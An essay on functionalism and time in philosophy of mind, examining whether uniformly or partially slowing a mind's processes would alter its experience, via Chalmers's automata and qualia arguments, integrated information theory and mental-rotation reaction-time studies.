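# Absolute speed and relative timing in the functional organization of a mind

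## Functional organization and the ways its timing can change

Functionalism, in the philosophy of mind, is the view that mental states depend on what the parts of a system do to one another, not on what the parts are made of. On this view, pain is whatever state injuries tend to cause and that in turn tends to cause wincing, distress and a wish for it to stop. Neurons fill this role in humans, but functionalists allow that something else could fill it in another creature or in a machine. Hilary Putnam gave the idea a precise form in 1967, and *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) treats that version as the canonical one. In it, a creature's psychological state is a state of the abstract machine that describes the creature, whatever physical material runs the machine.

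Most of the argument over functionalism has been about what a mind can be made of. Even if silicon could replace neurons with no loss to the mind, that would not settle whether a process lasting an hour could replace one lasting a second. Absolute speed is how much clock time a process takes, measured by a standard outside the system. Relative timing is the order of events in the system and the ratios between the intervals that separate them. A mind might need both to stay the same, only the relative timing, or only part of the relative timing, such as the order of events.

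### Components, states and dependencies

The philosopher David Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, defined a functional organization as a pattern of causal interaction, described abstractly: how a system's components affect one another and, perhaps, how they respond to its inputs and produce its outputs. To specify one, it is enough to give:

1. a number of components;
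2. for each component, a number of possible states;
3. the dependency relations, meaning how the state of each component depends on the previous states of all the components and on the inputs, and how the outputs depend on previous states.

The specification contains nothing else, and its only reference to time is the word "previous". The components could be neurons, chips or people with telephones, so long as their causal relations match it.

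Any real system has many functional organizations, because we can divide it coarsely or finely. At a very coarse level, Chalmers points out, the two hemispheres of a brain probably realize a simple two-component organization that many things that are not minds could share. Chalmers therefore requires the organization to be at "a fine enough grain", meaning fine enough to determine the system's behavioral capacities and dispositions. For a brain, Chalmers thinks that single neurons are probably fine enough and that a coarser level might be. This condition does not settle whether a system's dispositions include the timing of its behavior.

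Two systems must also be in corresponding states when they are compared. Otherwise a person would share an organization with a sleeping twin, who does not share the person's experiences. Chalmers calls two systems that meet all these conditions "functional isomorphs".

### An automaton with three parts

Chalmers makes "pattern of interaction" exact with an abstract machine called a combinatorial-state automaton, or CSA. Its state is a list of part-states, each with a finite number of possible values. Each part has a rule that determines its next value from the whole previous list and the input. Any outputs have rules of the same form.

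A small example has three parts, A, B and C, each of which is either 0 or 1, and a single input, I, which is also 0 or 1. Writing A′ for the next value of A, the rules are:

- A′ = I
- B′ = A
- C′ = 1 if A and B are both 1, and otherwise 0

If the machine starts at [0, 0, 0] and the input stays at 1, the state goes to [1, 0, 0], then [1, 1, 0], then [1, 1, 1]. If the input is 1 for a single step and 0 afterwards, the state goes to [1, 0, 0], then [0, 1, 0], then back to [0, 0, 0], and C, the third part, never comes on. C in effect detects inputs that last at least two steps.

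Implementation is the relation between a machine like this and a physical system. In brief, Chalmers argues in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, written in 1993 and published in 2011, that a physical system implements a computation when the causal structure of the system mirrors the formal structure of the computation. To implement the three-part machine, a system must have three distinct physical regions, one for each part, and there must be a way of sorting the physical states of each region into 0s and 1s. The machine has eight possible states and two possible inputs, which makes sixteen combinations. For each combination, being in that state and receiving that input must reliably cause the system to enter the state that the rules require. Three relays on a bench could meet these conditions, as could three clerks in separate rooms, each holding up a card and following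 a one-line instruction.

All sixteen combinations of state and input matter, including those that never come up. The run with the input held at 1 passes through only four of the eight states. Three lamps on a timer could light up in the same sequence, but they would keep doing so if somebody cut the input, so they do not implement the machine. Chalmers makes the same point about a videotape of a person's life, which might go through the right sequence of states without being a cognitive system.

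The strict conditions respond to an argument by Putnam, who came to reject the computational view of the mind. He argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical object implements every finite-state automaton, a simpler machine whose state is a single label with no parts. On this argument, if a rock's condition in successive minutes between 12:00 and 12:07 is called A, B, A, B and so on, the rock has "run" a machine that alternates between A and B. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that the rock matches one run of the machine but not its rules. But he also found that requiring an object to follow the rules is not enough for machines that have neither parts nor input. Any object that contains a reliable clock and a dial that stays where it is set implements every one of them, even under the strict conditions. Dividing the state into parts that can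 vary independently prevents this. A system built to fake a three-part automaton by the same method would have to triple in size at each step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size.

The three rules above give the order of the states but not their timing. A prime means "next", without specifying how many milliseconds later. Marcin Miłkowski (2011) has objected that abstract descriptions of this kind leave out timing, which is among the things cognitive science most needs. The number of steps is also a poor measure of time. Since each rule may depend on the entire previous state in any way, a CSA can perform any computation in a single step, as Curtis Brown points out in *Combinatorial-State Automata and Models of Computation*.

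### What the principle permits

The principle of organizational invariance holds that if a system has conscious experiences, then any system with the same functional organization, at a fine enough grain, has qualitatively identical experiences. Chalmers proposes it as a law of nature rather than a truth of logic, so a silicon isomorph with no inner life is conceivable but would not exist in the actual world. The case for the principle rests on thought experiments about replacing neurons with chips. Many philosophers reject it. John Searle thinks an arrangement of water pipes would not be conscious however it was organized, and Ned Block finds it bizarre that the population of China, suitably organized, should give rise to a group mind.

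*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) adopts the principle but also requires that the relevant organization belong to the system itself, not to an observer's description of it. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* adds a similar requirement and argues that a bare table of formal transitions neglects the temporal and dynamical properties on which consciousness may depend.

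Chalmers has a second name for the abstract pattern, causal topology, by analogy with the topology of a graph or network. A property of a system is an organizational invariant if it survives every change that leaves the causal topology alone. The list of such changes has five entries:

- moving the system in space;
- stretching, distorting, expanding or contracting it;
- replacing sufficiently small parts with others that perform the same local function, such as a chip for a neuron;
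- replacing the causal links between parts with others that preserve the same dependencies, such as an electrical link for a mechanical one in a telephone exchange;
- any other change that does not alter the pattern of causal interaction.

Most properties can change while the causal topology stays the same. An airplane moved to the ground can keep its causal topology, but it is no longer flying. If metal pieces gradually replace the digestive organs while preserving the causal pattern, food eventually stops being broken down. Chalmers claims that most mental properties, by contrast, are preserved whenever the topology is. The exceptions depend partly on the surroundings. A person who moves to a place where a proposition is false no longer knows it to be true, even if the brain has barely changed. For these properties, the topology determines only the internal contribution.

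The stretching on Chalmers's list is spatial, and no entry mentions stretching in time. The last entry would cover a change of pace if such a change leaves the pattern of causal interaction unaltered, but whether it does is the point at issue. The spatial changes can also affect timing. If somebody pulls the parts of a brain a hundred times farther apart and the signals between them travel no faster, every signal takes a hundred times as long to arrive. If somebody distorts the brain so that some connections lengthen and others do not, some signals fall behind the rest. Unless the experimenter speeds up the links to compensate, these changes, which Chalmers explicitly permits, also change the timing.

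### Four changes in timing

A simple device is enough to distinguish the relevant changes. A switch closes at 0 milliseconds (ms) and starts two separate circuits. One rings a bell at 10 ms, and the other lights a lamp at 30 ms. The order is switch, bell, lamp, and the intervals between these events are 10 ms and 20 ms, a ratio of 1 to 2.

In a uniform slowdown, every interval grows by the same factor. If that factor is two, events at 0, 10 and 30 ms move to 0, 20 and 60 ms. Their order stays the same, and the second interval is still twice as long as the first.

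With a varying common pace, all the parts still speed up or slow down together, but by a factor that changes over time. If everything runs at half speed until the bell rings and at one fifth of normal speed after that, the events now fall at 0, 20 and 120 ms. Their order is unchanged, but the ratio of the intervals between them goes from 1:2 to 1:5. Events that used to coincide still do, because they are slowed equally at each moment. A complete pause is the extreme case, in which the common pace drops to zero for a while and then recovers.

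A partial slowdown affects some parts and spares others. Suppose the bell's circuit becomes four times as slow while the switch and the lamp keep their clock times. The bell now rings at 40 ms, after the lamp lights at 30, so the order of the two events is reversed. A milder fault that only doubled the bell's delay would give times of 0, 20 and 30 ms, which preserves the order but changes the ratio. How much a reversal matters depends on what comes next. If the device contains a race, in which a further part responds to whichever of the two signals reaches it first, that part now responds to the lamp's signal instead of the bell's.

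The remaining possibility is that the surroundings change pace while the device does not. The switch, bell and lamp stay at 0, 10 and 30 ms. Suppose a door in the next room originally slammed at 20 ms, between the bell and the lamp. If outside events run twice as fast, the door slams at 10 ms, at the same time as the bell. If they run four times as fast, it slams at 5 ms, before the bell. The order of the device's events relative to outside events has changed, although nothing inside the device has.

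| Change | Switch, bell, lamp (ms) | Order | Interval ratio | Clock time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 10, 30 | switch, bell, lamp | 1 to 2 | original |
| Uniform slowdown | 0, 20, 60 | same | same | different |
| Varying common pace | 0, 20, 120 | same | different | different |
| Partial slowdown | 0, 40, 30 | bell and lamp reversed | different | different for the bell |
| Surroundings change pace | 0, 10, 30 | same inside the device | same inside the device | same inside the device |

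Let h be a function that maps the old time of an event to its new time. In the uniform slowdown, h(t) = 2t for every part. When the common pace varies, h can be any increasing function, but the same h still applies to every part. In a partial slowdown, the bell's circuit and the lamp's circuit need different functions. The times of three events in one run may not be enough to distinguish a partial slowdown from a varying common pace. The sequence 0, 20, 30 could come from a slow bell circuit, or from a whole device that ran slowly at first and then fast. To find out which, one would have to look at what the other parts were doing at the same moments.

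### Closed systems and real-time coupling

A closed system receives nothing from outside while it runs. A program that loads its data at the start, calculates and prints an answer is closed, and its speed affects only how long the user waits. The computer scientist Edward Lee writes in *Time for High Confidence Software Systems* that correct execution in an ordinary programming language "has nothing to do with how long it takes to do anything".

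Other systems interact continuously with surroundings whose pace they do not set, which is called real-time coupling. Ritchie and Klein (2023), in *Computing in the nick of time*, use the Atari 2600 version of Pac-Man as an example. The beam in a television of that period draws one line of the picture every 63.6 microseconds, whatever the program is doing. To draw the maze, the program has to set the graphics for the left half of the line and then change them as the beam crosses the screen, just before it starts on the right half. A program that performed the same operations in the same order at half the speed would ruin the picture, and one that ran too fast could ruin it as well. Ritchie and Klein conclude that correct timing is part of the task for such a device, and that the sequence of operations alone cannot explain how the device succeeds.

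The same contrast shows up when time is continuous. Chalmers allows that differential equations could take the place of the automaton's discrete steps. Let x be the state of a system, u its input, and dx/dt = f(x, u) the law by which the state changes. A copy that runs at half speed, and so reaches at time t the state that the original reached at t/2, obeys

dy/dt = ½ f(y, u(t/2)).

The copy passes through exactly the same states as the original, in twice the time, only if it receives no input or its input also arrives at half speed. If its surroundings keep their original pace, each input arrives at an earlier stage of the copy's progress, and its states will generally follow a different course. The factor of one half also means that the copy and the original obey different equations, although in the discrete version they obey the same rules. Whether a slow copy has "the same" dependencies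 therefore partly depends on how one chooses to write them down.

Slowing a coupled system and speeding up its surroundings have similar effects. The door's slam coincides with the bell if the device with the bell runs at half speed while the door still slams at 20 ms, or if the device keeps its pace while the world runs at double speed. Only someone with an outside clock could distinguish the two cases. If the device and the door slow down together, all the relations between them stay the same.

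Where a system ends is partly a choice. A brain connected to a simulated world is coupled to that world, but the brain and the simulation together may form a closed system. Chalmers draws the boundary further in for a person who is blind, deaf and paralyzed. One can count stimulation of the visual cortex as the input, or describe the person by an automaton with no inputs or outputs, whose internal parts are complex enough to be the basis of a mind. On that account, even a closed system can have a mental life.

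Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, list physical time among the unsettled objections to the idea that computation is enough for consciousness. They repeat two puzzles from Derek Shiller's earlier work. If somebody pauses a computation mid-experience for 1,000 years, does the experience stretch over the interval, or does the subject feel nothing during it? And if each tick of the system's clock took a millennium, would its experiences come and go? Campero and colleagues think a theory that made timing part of the computation would break with the letter of some versions of functionalism but keep to the spirit. That leaves open how much timing to include, and therefore which of the four changes alter the functional organization.

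## Chalmers's replacement circuit and the exception for speed

Chalmers supports organizational invariance with two thought experiments in which silicon chips replace neurons and work at the same speed. Near the end of the second, he considers chips that run much faster or slower, and concedes that the argument has a gap in that case.

### Fading Qualia

Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red or the ache of a headache. Chalmers's Fading Qualia argument assumes, in order to refute it, that a silicon copy of a person, which he calls Robot, could share the person's functional organization exactly and have no experience at all. He then imagines a long series of systems between the person and Robot. In the first, a chip replaces one neuron, with transducers that convert electrical and chemical signals to digital ones and back. In the next, a chip also replaces a neighboring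 neuron, and the two chips connect directly. The last system contains no neurons. Since each chip does exactly what its neuron did, the organization and behavior stay the same from one system to the next.

Suppose the person at the start of the series is at a basketball game, seeing bright red uniforms, hearing the crowd roar and feeling a throbbing headache, while Robot, in the same seat, experiences nothing. Experience must then disappear somewhere in the series. If it disappeared all at once, replacing a single neuron would eliminate a whole field of experience, and no known fundamental law contains a jump of that kind. If it faded, some system in the middle, which Chalmers calls Joe, would see pale pink while insisting that the uniforms were bright red. Joe would reason as well as the original person and have no delusion, yet he would be wrong about nearly everything in his own experience.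 Chalmers finds it much more plausible that experience does not fade, in which case Robot has it too.

Searle had imagined the same operation and suggested that the patient might be horrified to find the world going dark, yet hear their own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers replies that the patient could not have this new thought, because it would require some change in how the system functions, and the operation is defined to leave that functioning unchanged.

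### The backup circuit

A copy with different experiences is harder to rule out than a copy with none. If Robot saw blue where the person saw red, the systems in between could see intermediate colors without being badly wrong about anything. For this possibility Chalmers uses the Dancing Qualia argument, which goes as follows:

1. Suppose that a silicon copy sees blue where the person sees red.
2. Replace the person's brain with silicon a tenth at a time. Nobody could get from red to blue in ten unnoticeable jumps, so at least two neighboring stages must have noticeably different experiences.
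3. Find the circuit that is neural in one of these stages and silicon in the other. Install the silicon version in the head of the system that still has the neural one, as a backup. Both circuits receive the same signals, so their states keep in step, but a switch determines which of them affects the rest of the brain.
4. Flip the switch. The person now differs from the neighboring stage only by an idle piece of neural tissue, and so must have the neighbor's experience. The apple on the desk turns from red to blue. Flip the switch back and it turns red again.
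5. The person notices nothing. The organization is just what it would have been without the flip, so there is no start of surprise, no hesitation and no thought that something odd has happened.

Chalmers thinks it absurd that colors could dance before the eyes of an attentive, rational person who never noticed, so he rejects the supposition in step 1. The choice of a tenth of the brain is a compromise. If the switch exchanged half, one could say that it created a new person, who would have no reason to notice a change. Smaller portions avoid this problem, but the argument still cannot rule out a very slight shift, such as one between two shades of dark red that nobody can tell apart.

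### The exception and the repair

Step 3 works only if the backup circuit's timing is compatible with the rest of the brain. Suppose the neural circuit responds to a signal in 20 ms and the silicon one takes 20 seconds. When the switch flips, the rest of the brain carries on for 20 seconds without the output it needs. This is a partial slowdown, and the person might well stumble or fall silent. Chalmers accepts that one cannot simply put a circuit from a much faster or slower system into a brain and expect it to function normally.

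Chalmers repairs the argument by running the experiment on a slowed or speeded version of the whole system. Four systems illustrate this: a brain and its silicon copy, each at normal speed and a thousand times slower. Switching between circuits can test the normal brain against the normal copy, because their circuits are interchangeable, and likewise the slow brain against the slow copy. If the argument succeeds in both cases, the material makes no difference at either speed. Neither test compares the normal brain with the slow brain, which differ only in speed, and Chalmers concedes that the argument leaves open the possibility that a change in speed might invert qualia.

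Chalmers writes that it would be "quite arbitrary" for speed to invert experience when nothing else could. The other exception he allows is that a person's distant history might matter by itself, so that someone born in the Southern Hemisphere would see green where a physical twin born in the North saw red. He calls both hypotheses coherent but sees little reason to adopt either.

The strength of this argument depends on the premise that no other difference between chips and neurons could affect experience. Someone who already accepts that premise should find it strange for a law of nature to make an exception for speed. But someone who thinks experience depends on the brain's electrical rhythms would expect speed to matter, and would reject the premise.

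Chalmers extends the Fading Qualia argument to a brain in which tiny people replace the neurons, then take over one another's jobs, keeping written records, until one person does all the work. At one second per neuron, that person would need about 3,200 years to update all 10¹¹ neurons once, and any remaining neurons would have to wait. Unless the worker is extraordinarily fast, the later systems in this series are far slower than the earlier ones, so the argument applies to them only if slowing a system down doesn't affect its consciousness. Vasco, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses a similar case to argue against the view that computation suffices for consciousness. If an algorithm were conscious on a computer, he argues, it should also be conscious when somebody works through it by hand over many years. Intuitions about such a case are hard to interpret because the speed,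 the material and the number of parts working at once have all changed together.

### A switch for the speed of everything

A switch that controls the pace of the whole system can test a pure change of speed, which the backup circuit cannot do. The system here includes every neuron and synapse, the body, and everything that reaches the senses. The surroundings would have to be simulated, or otherwise under the experimenter's control, because ordinary daylight and sound cannot be slowed to match. The subject is looking at a red apple when the experimenter flips the switch, and everything slows to a thousandth of its former pace.

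The slowed brain goes through the same sequence of states as it would if nobody had touched the switch, but it takes five minutes to reach the state that the untouched brain reaches in 300 ms. If the slowed subject ever thought "that's odd", the same thought would have to occur at the corresponding point in the untouched run, where there was nothing odd to notice. The subject can't detect the change from the wall clock in the simulated room or from their own pulse, because both have slowed as well. A spectator outside would see the change at once, because a word that used to take a second to say now takes nearly 17 minutes.

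Warning the subject would not help either. *Direct Reference and Dancing Qualia* describes a case in which experimenters tell a man called Fred that half his visual field will change its qualia three or four times in five minutes without his knowing. The case concerns color, but a subject expecting three or four changes of speed would be just as unable to say when they happened.

So if slowing turned red into blue, an attentive subject would miss the change completely. Chalmers found that result absurd, and he could use it here to close the gap he left open. Ten successive halvings of the pace, which reduce it by a factor of 1,024, would correspond to his ten stages. If together they turn red into blue, at least one halving must produce a difference large enough to notice, and the experimenter can switch back and forth between the speeds on either side of it.

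The speed switch also avoids an objection to Chalmers's original switch. In *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument*, van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998) point out that flipping the original switch changes which physical system is speaking. They call the system with the neural cortex CarboBob and the one with the silicon cortex SiliBob. CarboBob sees red and SiliBob sees blue, but it does not follow that either of them experiences a change. They accept that one could reasonably identify individuals by their physical parts or by their functional organization, but think the argument begs the question if it relies on either. The speed switch leaves the parts in place and the order of states unchanged, so Bob remains the same individual unless pace itself is part of what makes him so.

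Their more general point survives. A person's experience can change without the person experiencing the change, and van Heuveln and colleagues think it plausible that experiencing a change requires some recollection of what came before. If remembering a color means having a present experience that the slow brain produces, the slowed subject's memory of the red apple may turn blue along with the apple. The subject would then compare blue with blue and find no difference. To block this, Chalmers needs the principle that a rational, attentive person can notice any large change in experience, including one that would alter the memory used to detect it. He defends the principle by asking what else stops us from worrying that our own qualia are dancing all the time as molecules in the brain shift about. That is a reason to want the principle to be true, but it falls some way short of showing that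 it is.

The experiment also assumes that everything slows at the same moment. If the visual cortex slowed even briefly before the areas it feeds, the subject might detect the partial slowdown. A further assumption is that judgment depends only on which states occur and in what order. A philosopher who thought that a judgment had to happen within some period of clock time would deny that the slowed subject was judging at all.

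The switch is a much weaker objection to the idea that slowing the brain removes experience altogether. Chalmers's own switch affects a tenth of the brain and leaves the person conscious throughout, whereas the speed switch affects the whole brain. If experience vanished while the brain ran slowly, the subject could not notice its absence, and after the brain returned to normal speed would remember looking at the apple without interruption. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, notes that ordinary consciousness may already have such gaps. Some researchers think that it comes in discrete frames, and a person would not notice the gaps between them because there would be no one "there" to register them.

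### One per cent at a time

A series of separate systems provides a stronger argument against the possibility that experience disappears. Each system has the same organization as the one before it but runs one per cent slower, in surroundings that match its pace. The pace has halved after 69 steps and is below a thousandth of the original after 688. No individual in the series changes speed, so nobody has to compare a present experience with a remembered one.

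Suppose the first system has vivid experiences and the last has none. If experience stops abruptly, then one system sees the apple as vividly as anyone and its neighbor sees nothing, although they differ only in that a reaction taking 300 ms in one takes 303 ms in the other. A law with such a threshold would be peculiar and would have to specify the critical speed. If experience fades instead, then a Joe somewhere around step 344, running at about 1/32 of normal speed, sees pale pink and sincerely describes a bright red apple.

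This argument assumes that a rational being is broadly right about its present experience, a more modest assumption than the one about noticing changes. Mogensen reports that Chalmers, who used to think Dancing Qualia the stronger argument, now prefers Fading Qualia. Ned Block has objected even to the more modest assumption. He suggests that, on a natural reading, Joe does have a functional pathology, because the processes he uses to examine his experience are misfiring. Chalmers counts Joe as healthy because Joe shares a healthy person's organization, and Block thinks this assumes the point in dispute. In the speed series, an opponent could say that a mind that takes five minutes to recognize an apple is not working properly, but all its conclusions follow from its evidence and arrive in time for everything in its surroundings, so the complaint would have to be about clock time alone.

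Mogensen avoids the problem differently, without supposing that anyone is mistaken. It may be vague whether a system in the middle of the series has the original vivid experience, but definite that it has no other. The statement "this system has that experience" then becomes gradually less true along the series, and no system definitely sees pale pink. Mogensen applies this to replacement by chips. If an experience is a certain brain-wide pattern of activity, the pattern stays the same as chips replace more of the brain, but it becomes less clear that it is a pattern of *brain* activity.

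The tissue is neural throughout the speed series, so the vagueness would have to come from something else, such as a theory that included pace in the definition of the pattern. If an experience had to involve oscillations in some frequency band, the limits of the band could be as vague as those of the word "brain", and the intermediate systems would be borderline cases. The series is therefore strongest against the view that slowing makes experience fade gradually or stop at a precise speed. It has little force against a theory with vague limits, and none against the idea that slowing gradually changes an experience of red into one of blue, because the intermediate systems would see the intermediate colors.

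### The comparison with time dilation

Relativity seems to offer a real example of a slowed mind. A spaceship traveling past Earth at 99.99995 per cent of the speed of light has a time dilation factor of 1,000. In coordinates fixed to Earth, every process in a passenger's brain, including nerve signals and chemical reactions, takes a thousand times as long as it would on Earth. Nobody expects the passenger to lose consciousness or see apples as blue. The argument is that if uniform slowing is harmless on the ship, it should be harmless in general.

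The obvious reply is that nothing has slowed for the passenger. A 300 ms reaction on the ship still takes 300 ms of proper time, which is the time measured by a clock travelling with the passenger. The slowing is also symmetrical, since in the ship's frame the brains of people on Earth run a thousand times too slowly, and those people feel fine. A brain slowed in a laboratory is different because its neurons are slow compared with the clock on the bench next to it in every frame of reference. A reaction that normally takes 300 ms takes five minutes by that clock.

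The comparison rules out any theory that makes experience depend on how long a brain process takes in a distant observer's coordinates, since different observers assign it different durations and there is only one passenger to have the experience. But a theorist who believes experience needs a certain pace can state the requirement in proper time, so that the passenger meets it and the slow brain in the laboratory does not. To make the laboratory case equivalent to the ship, one would have to slow everything around the brain too, including the vibrations of the atoms in the clock, and then there would be no local standard by which anything was slow.

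### Theories based on brain rhythms

Several theories of consciousness refer to what brains physically do over time. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth suggests that some brain functions may involve fine-grained timing that standard computation leaves out. The theories he lists as emphasizing dynamics include Francis Crick and Christof Koch's 1990 proposal that conscious perception involves neurons firing in synchrony in the gamma band, a range of fast brain rhythms.

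If experience depends on gamma-band synchrony, the effect of slowing a mind a thousandfold depends on whether synchrony is enough or the gamma frequency is also necessary. Groups of neurons that fired together before will still fire together, so the experience should survive if synchrony is enough. But their rhythm will be far too slow for the gamma band, and if that frequency is necessary, the experience should disappear. Evidence from brains running at their usual speed will not easily separate the two possibilities, because synchrony and gamma frequency occur together in those brains.

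In *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, the philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2023) says that nervous systems combine synaptic activity between particular cells with diffuse electrical oscillations across large regions, of the sort that an electroencephalogram records. He conjectures that this combination is central to felt experience, partly because a diffuse pattern can involve sight, touch, mood and tiredness all at once, as an experience does.

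His main examples come from fruit flies. Bruno van Swinderen and Ralph Greenspan found in 2003 that a shape moving across a fly's visual field produced oscillations of 20 to 30 cycles per second in the fly's brain. These oscillations varied with how rewarding the shape was and were much weaker in a sleep-like state. In a 2020 experiment, Martyna Grabowska and colleagues showed flies a large object and a small one that flickered at different rates. Normally a fly's brain activity matched the flicker of the large object. When the experimenters associated the small object with reward by using light to activate a reward circuit, the fly's own oscillations synchronized with the small object's flicker.

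Slowed a thousandfold, an oscillation of 20 to 30 cycles per second would take 33 to 50 seconds per cycle. If the flicker slowed too, the locking could continue. *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy* (Godfrey-Smith 2023) also describes a mechanism, taken from van Swinderen, in which slight differences in firing time determine which group's pattern a neuron contributes to. A uniform slowdown would leave each spike in its original group. As far as these relations go, a uniformly slowed brain still has what the view requires.

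Godfrey-Smith also counts the total time a process takes as functionally relevant. He rejects the idea of a perfect functional duplicate and holds that two systems are only more or less similar. In his view, if the process underlying an experience lasts a millisecond longer, the experience is slightly different, whether or not anyone can tell. Chalmers has argued that a replacement need only stay within the range of the brain's own random variation. That defense might cover one step of the speed series, in which a reaction takes about 3 ms longer, but it cannot cover all 688. For a thousandfold slowdown, Godfrey-Smith's position implies a definite difference in experience, at least in its length, but does not settle how much else would change. His position also undermines the principle that the switch arguments depend on, because it allows differences in experience that the subject cannot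 notice.

His objection to replacing neurons is less relevant here. He argues that chips will never behave exactly like the cells they replace, so small discrepancies in timing will build up until both the mind and the behavior have changed. The speed switch leaves the neurons in place and, by stipulation, slows every process in the tissue by the same factor, including the flow of ions behind the large-scale rhythms. One can doubt that anyone could slow a real brain so uniformly, but that is not an objection to the slowness itself.

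### The time grain of integrated information

Integrated information theory (IIT) gives time a more exact role. It identifies an experience with a structure of causes and effects within a physical system, and uses a quantity written φₛ to measure how far the system's causal power over itself exceeds what its parts would have separately. Calculating φₛ requires choosing a time step, because the calculation concerns how the system's present state constrains its states one step earlier and one step later. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) allows the step to be minutes, seconds, milliseconds or microseconds, and the correct one is whichever gives the highest φₛ. According to the review *Integrated information theory* (2026), this choice of time step determines both whether there is an experience and what it is like.

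In *Why does time feel the way it does?*, Comolatti, Grasso and Tononi (2024) assume a step of about 30 ms for a human brain, and expect its length to depend on how quickly synapses and cells can exert their full causal effect. The 30 ms figure fits with experiments on the shortest interval at which people can tell which of two stimuli came first, or can see that a light is flickering, whose results range from 10 to 60 ms. In the paper's model, a row of seven units holds a trace of the last 210 ms, and the row's state during a single step accounts for the whole experience of one note following another. On this account, the experienced present corresponds to a structure that exists within that step, not to a process that unfolds over the 210 ms.

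IIT predicts that a brain would have the same experience if everything in it ran a thousand times slower. Each transition between states would be as probable over 30 seconds as it had been over 30 ms. Every candidate time step would lengthen in the same proportion, so the selected step would go from 30 ms to 30 seconds, with the same φₛ and the same structure of causes and effects. Each state of the seven-unit row would hold a trace of three and a half minutes, but whether the subject's present would in any sense last that long is a further question.

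A variant of the theory gives a similar answer. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) picks the unit of subjective time that maximizes the rate at which a system integrates information. In a uniformly slowed brain, all the rates fall by a factor of 1,000 but their ranking stays the same, so the unit with the highest rate is again a thousand times longer. On the paper's account, different animals have different units. Humans can follow a flickering light up to about 60 cycles per second, while the blowfly *Lucilia sericata* can follow one up to about 180.

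These predictions hold only if the slowdown includes everything that affects how one state leads to the next. If an experimenter slowed the neurons but left the random jostling of molecules at its usual rate, each 30-second step would contain a thousand times as much jostling as a 30 ms step did. If this noise weakened the link between successive states, φₛ would fall, and a different grain or set of units might have the highest φₛ. IIT would then predict a different experience or none.

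How a brain is slowed matters even more. Giulio Tononi, who originated IIT, and Koch hold that a digital simulation of a human brain would experience nothing, even if it reproduced every neuron and synapse. According to *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), their reason is that each transistor in a conventional computer depends on only a tiny part of the rest of the machine, so the computer integrates very little information whatever program it runs. On IIT, a brain whose neurons ran a thousand times slower would keep its experiences, while a simulation of it would have none, even at full speed.

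## Reaction times and an automaton without a clock

In integrated information theory, every conscious system has a time step measured in milliseconds. The steps of a combinatorial-state automaton have no length, so a physical system can follow its rules at a microsecond per step or a year per step. Psychologists, however, learn much of what they know about mental processes by timing them. A description of the mind without durations may omit part of what a mind is, or it may omit only evidence that psychologists use to study it.

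### Rotating an object in the mind

*Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects* (Shepard and Metzler, 1971) reports a classic timing experiment. Eight adults each saw 1,600 pairs of line drawings. Each drawing showed ten cubes joined face to face in a rigid arm with three right-angled bends. In half of the pairs, the two objects had the same shape, and their orientations differed by 0 to 180 degrees in steps of 20. In the other half, one object was a rotated mirror image of the other, so no rotation could make them match. The subjects pulled one lever for "same" and another for "different", as quickly as they could without making mistakes, and were right 96.8 per cent of the time.

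For matching shapes, response time rose linearly with the angle between them. It was about one second for every subject when the orientations were the same, and four to six seconds, depending on the subject, when they were 180 degrees apart. Half of the matching pairs differed by a turn in the plane of the page and half by a turn in depth. A turn in depth alters a drawing much more, but subjects took no longer to respond to it. Shepard and Metzler analyzed each subject and each type of turn separately and found no significant curvature in any of the 16 cases.

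All the subjects said they imagined one object turning until it lined up with the other, and that they could not do this faster than a certain rate. The slope of the line gives an average rate of roughly 60 degrees per second. Subjects must have spent part of each response time on other work, such as deciding which way to turn the object. But those who knew the axis and direction in advance were at most 20 per cent faster, so Shepard and Metzler tentatively attributed the other 80 per cent of the time to the rotation itself.

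### What a sequence of steps explains

Many obvious methods of comparing two shapes would not produce this straight line. Computer graphics programs usually rotate an object by multiplying its coordinates by a matrix, which takes as long for 20 degrees as for 180. *A Parallel-Process Model of Mental Rotation* (Funt, 1983) describes a program that needs more steps for larger angles, whatever the speed of the hardware.

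The program represents an object as if it were inside a hollow sphere with small processors spread over the surface. Each processor stores the distances at which the line from it to the center crosses the object's surface, and can pass this information only to its immediate neighbors. A comparison goes as follows:

1. The program works out the orientation of each object from its moments of inertia, and from these the axis and angle of the rotation that would align the two.
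2. It divides the angle into equal increments, none larger than the spacing between neighboring processors on the sphere's equator.
3. At each increment, every processor calculates where its piece of the object has moved, and hands the piece to a neighbor if it has left the processor's own region.
4. After the last increment, each processor checks whether its piece of the rotated object matches its piece of the other one.

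Only the third stage repeats more often for a larger angle. If each increment is 5 degrees, a turn of 90 degrees takes 18 increments and a turn of 180 takes 36. This explains why doubling the angle doubles the time spent rotating, as long as all the increments last equally long. If each increment lasted slightly longer than the one before, the line would curve upward, even though the sequence of states would be the same.

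The sequence does not explain the rate of 60 degrees per second. Increments of 5 degrees produce that rate only if each lasts about 83 ms, and nothing in the program implies this.

A CSA could give the same answers without producing a straight line, because, as Brown points out, it can perform any computation in one step. Funt's program produces the line because its processors communicate only with their neighbors. A CSA can have the same restriction if the rule for each part depends only on the parts next to it. Response times can therefore be evidence about which parts of a brain depend on which others, even if a complete list of those dependencies contains no times.

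### The objection from real time

Tim van Gelder and Robert Port argued in 1995 that a theory of cognition should specify when things happen as well as what happens. They object that computational models leave out the timing. To predict a response time from such a model, researchers must add assumptions about how long each operation takes, which van Gelder and Port regard as ad hoc. They belong to a school that instead models the mind with differential equations, much as physicists model a pendulum. A differential equation gives the state of the system at every instant without these added assumptions. In a later defense of the approach, van Gelder separated its claim that cognitive agents are dynamical systems from its claim that we can understand them as such.

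In *The Place of Time in Cognition*, Weiskopf agrees that it makes no sense to ask how long a Turing machine spent in state 209, because "Turing Machine time is just order". But he rejects the conclusion that computational models are therefore inadequate, and responds separately to the claims that cognition is continuous and that its timing matters.

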